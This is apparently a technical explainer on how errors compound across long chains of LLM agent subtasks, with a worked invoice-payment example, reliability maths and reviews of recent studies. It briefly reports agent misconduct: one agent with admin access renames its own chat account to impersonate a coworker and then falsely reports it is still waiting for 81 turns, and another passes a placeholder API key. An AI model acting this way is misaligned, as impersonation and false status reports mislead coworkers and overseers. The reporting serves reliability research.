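# Keeping errors from compounding in long chains of agent subtasks

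## What it means for one step to depend on another

An AI agent uses a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, uses a tool (such as a web search, a spreadsheet or a bank's payment interface), reads the result and chooses again. Agents already work in software engineering, healthcare and customer service, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that their actions there can be irreversible. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness assembles the text given to the model (its context), calls the tools and tracks the state of the job.

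A step is one subtask of a long job, with an input, an output and sometimes an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. A chain is a sequence of steps in which later steps use the outputs of earlier ones, and a handoff is the point where one step's output becomes another's input. One agent may carry out the whole chain, or each step may have its own agent. The dependence is much the same either way, except that a single agent has the earlier output further up in its context, while a separate agent receives it as a message. Problems start when one of these outputs is wrong and the chain continues.

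*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the dependence of system A on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. It defines trust as accepted dependence and allows that the acceptance may be "unthinking". In the paper's terms, the less A does to tolerate B's failures, the more A trusts B. By that measure, a payment step that pays out whatever amount it receives trusts the earlier steps completely, whether or not anyone decided that it should.

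Later steps usually take earlier outputs as true, largely because they often have nothing to compare them with. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents that wrote reports on company accounts. A researcher agent extracted figures from financial filings, an analyst agent computed changes and ratios, a writer agent wrote these up, and a reviewer agent checked the text for consistency. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer never saw the filings. In their illustration, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion. The analyst derives an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chains, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

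Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures just after the first agent had finished, then searched for them with two detectors: a GPT-4o judge that could assess only plausibility and a program that matched numbers against the source material. Right after the alteration, the two together found 97.7% of the wrong figures, but in the final reports 23.7% escaped both. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is old and small, and a current model might flag the altered figures more often, though it still couldn't check a number against a filing it doesn't have. In a second version of the chain, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, 92.2% of the altered figures got past the analyst and 60.7% reached the end.

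An agent that receives misleading information may adopt it, but it may also revise or reject it, as Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran the same tasks with and without a planted error and compared each agent's inputs with its outputs. They then used the responses of individual agents to predict how strongly whole systems would react to an error, with a mean rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. A builder can therefore measure how readily an agent adopts a wrong input.

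### A payment run in six steps

Suppose a company has an agent pay its suppliers through a chain of six steps. The right-hand column shows what happens to one invoice at each step.

| Step | Job | What happens to one invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read 400 invoices into a table | The invoice shows "1.250,00", which in much of Europe means one thousand two hundred and fifty. The agent enters 1.25. |
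| 2 | Normalise currencies and supplier names | The amount is already in euros. The agent labels it EUR and replaces the name on the letterhead with the supplier's registered name. |
| 3 | Match invoices to purchase orders | Supplier and order number agree with an order for 1,250.00 euros. |
| 4 | Flag discrepancies | The agent flags every invoice that bills more than its order. This one bills less, so it gets no flag. |
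| 5 | Write the payment file | The agent writes a line for 1.25 euros. The file has the right format, and its total equals the sum of its lines. |
| 6 | Submit the payments | The bank accepts the file and the supplier receives 1.25 euros. |

It is easy to misread "1.250,00" as 1.25, because English notation uses the comma to separate thousands, and removing it leaves 1.25000. Every later step is consistent with the misread amount, but the company still owes the supplier 1,248.75 euros.

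It is hard to find a step after the first that did its own job badly. Step four seems the most likely, because the agent had both the invoice amount, 1.25, and the order amount, 1,250.00. But suppliers often bill an order in parts, so a rule that flagged every invoice below its order would give the accounts department too many false alarms. The rule could still be called poor, since it accepts an invoice for a thousandth of the order. A tighter rule would catch this error but probably miss a smaller one, such as 1,250 becoming 1,205.

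Let *g*ₖ be what step *k* should do with its input, and *y*ₖ what it actually produces (leaving aside side inputs such as the purchase orders). Steps two to six are all correct in the sense that *y*ₖ = *g*ₖ(*y*ₖ₋₁). The final output is then *g*₆(*g*₅(*g*₄(*g*₃(*g*₂(*y*₁))))), which is right for whatever invoices *y*₁ describes, but here *y*₁ describes an invoice that nobody sent.

Real runs go wrong in a similar way. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different coworker. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. Wang and colleagues remark that no single step is a familiar model error, and the damage comes from how the steps connect.

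They also had an AI model, Claude, read 95 failed runs in full. In 72% of them, an observation or message logged before the failure contradicted the mistaken belief, much as the purchase order contradicts the 1.25. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Because a model made these judgements, the exact percentages may be off, but labelling errors alone can't explain how often agents had the evidence and didn't use it.

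### Fault, error and failure

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish three things that everyday speech would call "the error". A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

In the payment run, the fault is that step one reads full stops as decimal points. It stays dormant while the invoices come from Dublin and becomes active with the first one from Hamburg. The error is the 1.25 in the table, and the failure is the incorrect payment.

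Whether the wrong table counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the boundary. Step one's job is to deliver a table, so delivering a wrong one is a failure of step one. That failure is an external fault for step two and puts an error into step two's state, and so on down the chain. For the company, nothing has failed yet, because the error is still inside the chain. Avižienis and colleagues call such an error latent as long as no one detects it.

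A latent error does not always cause a failure. Redundancy somewhere in the system may stop it, or the system may never use the wrong part of its state. If the invoice is a duplicate and step three discards it, the 1.25 is discarded too. No sign of the fault remains, but the fault will still be there next month.

The distinction matters most when someone has to repair the damage. Better instructions on number notation remove the fault but leave the 1.25 in the table. Correcting the table removes the error if no later step has copied it. Once the bank has paid, somebody also has to send a second payment.

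Wang and colleagues apply the same vocabulary to agents, but add that an ordinary integrity check is not enough for an agent. Such a check shows only that nobody has altered a stored item since it was saved, and whether the item is right also depends on its meaning and source. The 1.25 would pass the check because nothing has corrupted it, but it belongs to no invoice.

### Three ways a chain goes bad

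In the simplest case, errors accumulate because each step can make a new mistake of its own. For example, step two confuses two suppliers with similar names, and step five leaves out a line for unrelated reasons. *Maat* (Elina, 2026), a paper on software that validates handoffs between agents, gives the usual formula for this case. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the failures are independent, the chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. For six steps at 99%, that is about 94%. Elina treats the formula only as an intuition, because steps that reuse each other's outputs do not fail independently.

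Inheritance is the clearest case of that. The 1.25 is a single mistake that five later steps copy. Elina demonstrates the same thing with a short chain that goes from intake to pricing to invoice. The pricing step applies a 40% discount where the contract authorises 10%. The arithmetic is correct and the message has the right form, so without a check against the contract, the chain issues the discounted invoice. Making the later steps more accurate doesn't help against an inherited mistake, because a more accurate step for writing payment files would just copy the 1.25 more reliably.

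A mistake can also make further mistakes more likely. A language model continues the text in front of it, and when that text contains the model's own earlier mistakes, the model tends to make more of them. This tendency is known as self-conditioning. Suppose the agent reads the invoices one after another in a single session. After entering 1.25 for one of them, it may be more likely to enter 3.40 for a later "3.400,00", because it is following the pattern in its own table. The second mistake would not be inherited from the first, since the later total did not depend on the earlier one and the agent could still read it from the invoice.

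Thirty wrong payments can look alike whether they come from thirty separate slips, one wrong exchange rate that all thirty share, or a bad first entry that the agent went on imitating. One way to tell is to correct the earliest wrong value and rerun only the later steps. Errors inherited from that value should disappear, leaving the independent ones. If the mistakes become less frequent only when the agent redoes the work without its old entries in its context, self-conditioning is the likelier explanation. A single run can include more than one of these causes, which is why the protocol of Wang and colleagues has a separate place for a second fault with its own cause.

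### An idea from program proving

Programmers began addressing a version of this problem decades ago by writing down what each part of a program assumes. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), building on work by R. W. Floyd, attached to a piece of program a precondition that must hold before it runs and a description of what will hold when it finishes. Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981) gave a similar pair to each process in a network whose parts communicate only by messages, which is closer to a chain of agents, and used the pairs to prove properties of the whole network. Jones's *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (1983) introduced rely-conditions and guarantee-conditions for programs that run side by side and interfere with one another. He wanted developers to catch false assumptions before building on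 them, rather than in late testing. Stark's *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties* (1986) treated the earlier schemes as related because each records what a part relies on and what it provides in return. Meyer's *Applying "Design by Contract"* (1992) brought the idea to working programmers as a contract between client and supplier. His example is a Paris courier who must deliver within four hours, but owes nothing to a customer whose parcel is too heavy or who has not paid.

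These schemes all verify each part against stated assumptions about the others, then verify that the others provide what it assumes. In the payment run, step two assumes that every amount in the table equals the amount on the invoice. Nobody wrote that down, so nobody asked whether step one could guarantee it. Researchers now write such pairs of assumptions and guarantees for agents. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each step a precondition and a postcondition, but has to assume that a model starting from the precondition can reach the postcondition. The borrowed idea fits badly here because Hoare could state exactly what an assignment does to a variable, and no one has a comparable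 rule for a language model reading an invoice. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan as a whole. A contract can still specify what a step must provide to the next one, but how often the step does so has to be measured.

The builder therefore starts by measuring how fast success falls as a chain gets longer, then finds where errors enter and why they go unnoticed. The builder then writes the contracts. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste et al., 2018) sets out the theory behind their exact form, but steps carried out by a language model need a looser version. Next, the builder sets an error budget, the total failure probability allowed for the chain, and chooses the checks between steps to meet it. Splitting the work into small pieces and voting on each also helps keep the chain within the budget, and recovery deals with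 the outputs that a check rejects. Only then can the builder test the finished chain and judge how much of the method the evidence supports.

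## Measuring how fast success falls as a chain gets longer

If a whole chain has to succeed with probability *s*, it can have about ln *s* / ln *p* steps, which comes from solving *p*ⁿ = *s* for *n*. This limit is the horizon at success rate *s*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives it by assuming that every step is equally reliable, that mistakes are independent and that the agent never corrects one.

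| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

For *p* close to 1, ln *p* is nearly −(1 − *p*), so an agent that makes a tenth of the mistakes can complete a chain about ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% matters a lot in a long chain, even though it would barely change the score on a benchmark of single questions. The required success rate matters just as much. At 99% per step, the agent completes a 69-step chain about half the time, but if 99 runs out of 100 must succeed, the chain can have only one step.

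The probability of a flawless run is the product of each step's accuracy given that all earlier steps were right. This product equals *p*ⁿ as long as that accuracy is the same for every step and input. The steps don't have to be independent, because a mistake can only affect later steps in a run that is no longer flawless. But *p* has to be measured on steps with no earlier mistakes, since an average that includes steps after a mistake will often be too low.

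Success falls as a chain gets longer even when the steps don't use each other's outputs. If the agent in the payment run reads each of 400 invoices correctly with probability 0.999, the whole table is right with probability 67%. Dependence between steps affects how much damage an error does, so one wrong exchange rate can spoil hundreds of payments while a misread invoice spoils only one.

### How much damage a first mistake can do

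Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert, studied this damage well before language-model agents existed. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell considered a learner that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. A program that learns to drive from a good driver sees only the middle of the lane. Once it drifts to the edge, it has no examples to follow and may do everything wrong from then on. In the worst case, a first mistake at step *t* of *T* spoils all *T* − *t* + 1 remaining steps, including the current one. Summed over all *t*, the expected loss grows with ε*T*², where *T* is the number of steps.

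With ε = 0.001, a learner that recovered immediately from every mistake would average 0.1 wrong steps in a run of 100 and 0.2 in a run of 200. A worst-case learner would average about 4.9 and 18.8. Both learners have the same chance of a flawless run, so *p*ⁿ cannot distinguish them.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in 2011. The learner acts, the expert labels the correct actions for the situations the learner reached, and the learner trains again on the larger set of examples. The bound then grows roughly in proportion to *T*, as long as the expert could recover from a single mistake with limited further loss. The quadratic bound is a worst case, and many chains will stay far below it. An agent risks approaching it if its training included few examples of continuing after its own mistakes.

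### Models that imitate their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested what language models do after their own mistakes, using a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They scored a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its own previous total, so an inherited mistake did not count as a new one.

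All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would produce that result, so a builder who tested only the first turn would have been far too optimistic.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an entirely correct history, presumably because the context had become long, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history but still got worse with a faulty one, which is the evidence for self-conditioning.

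Self-conditioning can't explain the mistakes that ended the flawless runs within 15 turns, because those runs had no earlier mistakes in context to imitate. It adds mistakes to runs that already contain some, which lowers step accuracy averaged over whole runs.

"Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, are largely unaffected by earlier errors in their context. The accuracy of the thinking versions of Qwen3 at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train these models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation of the text. They also suggest that removing the models' earlier reasoning from the context may help, because the models then work out each turn afresh. If the first explanation is right, reinforcement learning would be loosely related to DAgger, since it trains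 a model on situations that the model's own actions have produced. For non-thinking models, deleting the earlier turns helped, while asking them to verify their answers only partly solved the problem.

Inherited errors are therefore probably the bigger worry for a chain that runs on a thinking model. Such a model would still add the next number correctly to a wrong total.

The same study measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% success. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. If its accuracy was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 additions. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may go further. But adding numbers is much easier than most of what agents do, and Sinha and colleagues call progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

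### Whether success falls geometrically

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested more directly whether success falls as *p*ⁿ, using 10,664 runs on chains of known length. Nine models each did four tasks: keeping account balances, following a variable through repeated reassignments, applying a series of edits to a short string, and using a tool to follow a hidden path from node to node. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. In the other eight, success mostly held up until a critical length and then collapsed.

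The geometric curve does better than two alternatives, but it can still be inaccurate. Under *p*ⁿ, doubling the length of a chain should square its success rate. On the node task, Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the eight-hop paths, so it should have completed about 76% of the sixteen-hop ones, but it completed only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, rather than the predicted 45%. Tests that stopped at eight hops would have missed most of the decline in both models.

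The models in this study are old (GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku are among them), so the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform. Two of the findings about causes are more interesting. The first is that average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal takes this to mean that the risk of a mistake rises during a run. That is possible, but a constant rate of new mistakes would also make accuracy fall, because a wrong balance usually stays wrong. The exception is when the scoring gives credit for a correct update of a wrong balance, as it did in the study by Sinha and colleagues.

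The second finding is that success fell faster when Mittal cut the agent's history short, a common way to save money, while keeping the number of operations the same. Each doubling of the chain reduced the log-odds of success by 0.69 with the short history and by 0.44 with the full one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the steps a task needs, the text a model can attend to and the information a system retains. Cutting the history changes the last two together, so the agents may have done worse because they lost information they still needed. This explanation would also fit with Sinha and colleagues' result that deleting earlier turns can help, because a running total requires only the latest value and the old turns contain little else except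 mistakes to imitate.

Builders are better off ignoring Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks, because they don't follow from the paper's own law. Mittal starts from an average step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100, but 0.61⁸ is about 0.02 and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. No single reliability gives both projections, since 42% over 8 steps requires about 0.90 per step and 24% over 100 steps requires about 0.986. The projections may be averages over many combinations of model and task, some of which hardly ever fail.

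More realistic tasks give a less regular picture. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs in total. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With the simpler of two harnesses, the average success rates on a single attempt were:

| Human time | Success on one attempt |
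|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% |
| 2 hours or more | 52.1% |

This decline is much slower than *p*ⁿ would give if *n* were the number of minutes instead of steps. Under that formula, an agent that completes 76.3% of five-minute tasks would complete fewer than 1% of two-hour tasks.

Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that success falls faster than geometrically. For one model, Qwen3 30B, they assume long tasks are about four times as long as short ones, predict a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, and observe 22.2%. But their short tasks take a person at most five minutes and their long ones at least thirty. With a factor of twelve, the predicted rate would be about 4%, which is lower than the observed rate.

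How fast success falls depends on the unit of length, and the time a task takes a person is a poor unit for this purpose. With credit for partly finished work, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The number of tool calls probably explains much of this difference. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight calls, while software tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25.

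Accumulated errors also account for only part of the decline in software. The share of runs in which the model GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. An agent that stops this early has had little time to accumulate errors, so the longer tasks were probably also harder from the start, though Khanal and colleagues see the rise as a sign that one error leads to another. The harness also cut runs off at a step limit and at 120,000 input tokens, which would hurt long tasks most.

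### Twenty edits to one document

Accumulated damage is hard to measure when nobody knows the right final answer. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoid this problem by using pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. In one example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference is damage.

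Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, strings together ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, on real documents from 52 fields. The model starts each interaction without seeing its earlier conversation, so mistakes can carry over only through the files. A separate program for each field compares the content of the final document with that of the original. For example, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't count as an error, but changing it to 800 grams counts as serious damage.

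After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had average scores of 80.9, 73.1 and 71.5 out of 100. The headline claim that frontier models corrupt about 25% of a document comes from these scores, though strictly they show a 25% loss of similarity. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Short tests predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two interactions, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

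The average score declines smoothly, but individual documents degrade unevenly. Laban and colleagues found that about 80% of the damage came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by ten points or more, while many others left the document nearly intact. GPT-5.4 also did worse on longer documents, ending with 91.4 points on those of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. A basic set of tools for running code and editing files did not help, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with it.

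Python code was the main exception. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts the average loss there below 1%. It also describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with a simplified harness, and warns against reading it as a measure of production systems, which can use verification loops and specialised tools. That warning is fair, but the benchmark is still a good measure of an unchecked chain, which a builder needs as a baseline before deciding which checks to add.

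### Risk per minute

The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, rather than how long it can work alone. METR would also not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

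GPT-5, from August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). By March 2026, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR then said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

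METR's trend is more reliable than its individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons are even less reliable when applied to other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's chart is therefore a poor source for the per-step accuracy a builder should expect.

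METR's data started a useful debate about the shape of the decline. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The success rate would then be *p*ⁿ, with *n* counting minutes instead of steps, and would halve each time the task grew by the length of the 50% horizon. If Ord is right, anyone who knows the 50% horizon can calculate the others. The 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 32%, of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

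If GPT-5's risk of failure per minute were constant, its 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure is 25 minutes. On the curve METR fits, a gap this wide between the two horizons implies that the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer.

But the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in this flat stretch, where a small change in measured success can move the horizon by many minutes. The flat stretch is also a problem for a constant hazard, which would make a 30-minute task much riskier than a 2-minute one. Human minutes may be a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

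### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Pooling different tasks can also produce a falling risk. Suppose half of the company's batches contain only invoices in English number notation, and the agent reads each invoice correctly with probability 99.9%. The other half contain only invoices in Continental notation, which it reads correctly with probability 95%. A batch succeeds if every amount in it is right.

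| Invoices in a batch | English notation | Continental notation | All batches | Formula with the average accuracy, 97.45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 79% | 77% |
| 20 | 98% | 36% | 67% | 60% |
| 50 | 95% | 8% | 51% | 27% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.6% | 46% | 8% |

Both kinds of batch follow *p*ⁿ exactly, but the pooled success rate drops quickly and then almost levels off. This happens because more than nine in ten of the batches that are still flawless after the fiftieth invoice are in English notation, and those were unlikely to fail from the start. Someone who saw only the pooled column could mistakenly conclude that the agent becomes more careful after that point.

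Real agents show signs of the same mixture. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and if every run were a coin toss, GPT-5 would succeed all six times on only 1.6% of tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite a similar result from a customer-service benchmark, where GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 2% of them.

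The severe failures in DELEGATE-52 fit the pattern too. In 13.9% of its runs, GPT-5.4 had a severe failure within the first round trip. Among runs with none through 14 interactions, the risk fell to about 5% per round trip. Some documents are probably easier than others, and these make up more of the remaining runs. The edits also repeat in most runs, so an edit that caused no severe failure the first time may well cause none the next time.

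Ord's constant hazard could therefore hold for each kind of task even though the pooled data contradict it. Pooling can also mislead in the other direction. If the longer chains in a sample also contain harder steps, their success falls faster than length alone would explain.

### Measuring one's own chain

A builder needs past jobs with known correct results, ideally for every step. For the payment run, these could be a few hundred invoices whose amounts, purchase orders and payments somebody has already reconciled.

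1. Decide what counts as success for the chain. Then score each step in two ways: whether its output is right for the input it received, and whether its output is right for the original job. In the example with the 1.25 euros, the later steps pass the first test and fail the second. Where no correct result exists, a round trip like those in DELEGATE-52 can stand in for it, for instance splitting the table by supplier and merging it again.

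2. Run the chain at several lengths, each twice the last, up to the length it will have in use. If success at one length is well below the square of success at half that length, accuracy is getting worse along the way or the longer jobs are harder. If it is well above, the agent may be repairing mistakes or the sample may mix easy and hard jobs.

3. Repeat each job several times. Jobs that always fail need a different remedy from jobs that fail now and then, because another attempt will rarely rescue them. Report results separately for groups that are likely to differ, such as the two number notations.

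4. For every run, record the first mistake. Divide the number of first mistakes at each step by the number of runs that were still correct when they reached it. In real runs without reference answers, finding that step takes careful labelling. Runs that hit a time or token limit count as failures, since an agent in trouble is more likely to hit one.

5. To find out whether the agent imitates its own mistakes, give it the same late step with a correct history and with a faulty one, but with the same correct input. If accuracy drops only with the faulty history, removing old outputs from the context may help, as long as the agent keeps the facts it still needs.

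With made-up numbers, the fourth item might give this for 200 runs of the payment chain:

| Step | Runs still correct | First mistakes | Risk at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read invoices | 200 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 2. Normalise currencies and names | 190 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 3. Match purchase orders | 188 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 4. Flag discrepancies | 187 | 6 | 3.2% |
| 5. Write the payment file | 181 | 1 | 0.6% |
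| 6. Submit the payments | 180 | 0 | 0% |

The chain succeeds in 180 of 200 runs, or 90%. A constant accuracy of 98.3% per step would give the same success rate, but that figure wouldn't show that 16 of the 20 failures begin at steps one and four. 180 runs are far too few to measure a very small risk, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean that submitting payments is safe.

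## Finding where errors enter and why they go unnoticed

A count of the first mistake in each run, like the one for the 200 payment runs, shows where runs go wrong but not why nobody stopped a wrong amount before it reached the bank. To find out why, the builder has to read some failed runs from beginning to end.

### What to record about a failed run

Wang and colleagues had Claude fill in a 38-field form for each of their 95 failed runs. A builder can probably get most of the benefit from four fields: the first mistake, the state that carried it forward, the evidence against it and the visible symptom. Here they are for the payment run and for a real run in which an agent had to build a website inside an existing code repository.

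| | Payment run | Website run |
|---|---|---|
| First mistake | Step 1: the agent enters 1.25 for "1.250,00". | Step 2: the command for moving into the repository's folder fails without a message, and the agent takes the silence for success. |
| State that carried it | The amount in the table, later the payment file | The agent's belief about which folder it is in, later the files it writes there |
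| Evidence against it | The order for 1,250.00 euros, at step 3 | No clear sign before the symptom, though printing the name of the current folder would have settled it |
| Visible symptom | The supplier asks for the missing 1,248.75 euros. | Step 23: an error message that the folder is not a repository |

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the website run as a typical silent failure. By the time the error message appeared, the agent had written the whole site into the wrong folder. To notice the error, the agent in the payment run only had to compare two numbers it already had, whereas the agent in the website run would have had to gather new information.

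The table is usually easiest to fill in from the bottom up. The builder starts with the symptom and traces each wrong value back to a step that produced a wrong output from correct inputs.

That step may not be the earliest error in the run, because agents repair some of their errors. Wang and colleagues compared Claude's choice with the human one on 88 runs in which people had already marked the decisive mistake, the one that would have prevented the failure if corrected. The two choices were within one step of each other in 59% of the runs. Claude's was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the marked step acted on. In most of the 11 runs where Claude's was later, the agents had repaired the marked mistake and failed because of another one.

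The builder should search the logs for crashes before looking for faulty reasoning. In 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a plain text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

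### Where errors enter

In the same 88 runs, the first mistake came at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom followed after another 67%. Across all 95 runs, 42% of these mistakes were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications. In one of these, an agent passed the placeholder "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, which reported success. A further 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. Wang and colleagues have no figures on how well human annotators would agree with Claude, and they expect a human check to change some of these categories.

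Zhao and colleagues studied 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs by seven models on command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and people made the final decision on each one. The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the run was beyond rescue by about step 12 (meaning only that the agent never recovered after that point), and the first visible sign appeared around step 16. The window for repair in a typical run was just one step, shorter than the gap between these medians, though about a fifth of the runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

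In 58% of the failed runs, the agent already had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 33%. The most common single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unverified assumption. For example, one agent received the message "sudo: not found", meaning the program for running commands as administrator was missing. It concluded that it lacked permission and set up the shared folder somewhere else. The models all date from 2025, so knowledge gaps may well be rarer now.

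*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, has a less uniform result. It covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use (including the command line) and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and in software engineering and computer use every step is also labelled correct or wrong. A step counts as wrong if it changes something, is wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

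In TRAVERSE, the part of the data they released as a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 in computer use and step 14 in software engineering. Flawed runs in both fields had a median length of about 24 steps, so software agents typically went wrong after the middle of the run. Zhao and colleagues reported the same figure for computer use, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because both teams took many of their runs from the same published collection.

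About 43% of the failed runs had no first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually over several weak decisions. Their definition also covers failures such as a payment agent sending money to the wrong place because nobody recorded that a supplier had closed its bank account, even though no step was wrong on the available evidence. The builder won't find a faulty step in such a run and should look at the inputs instead.

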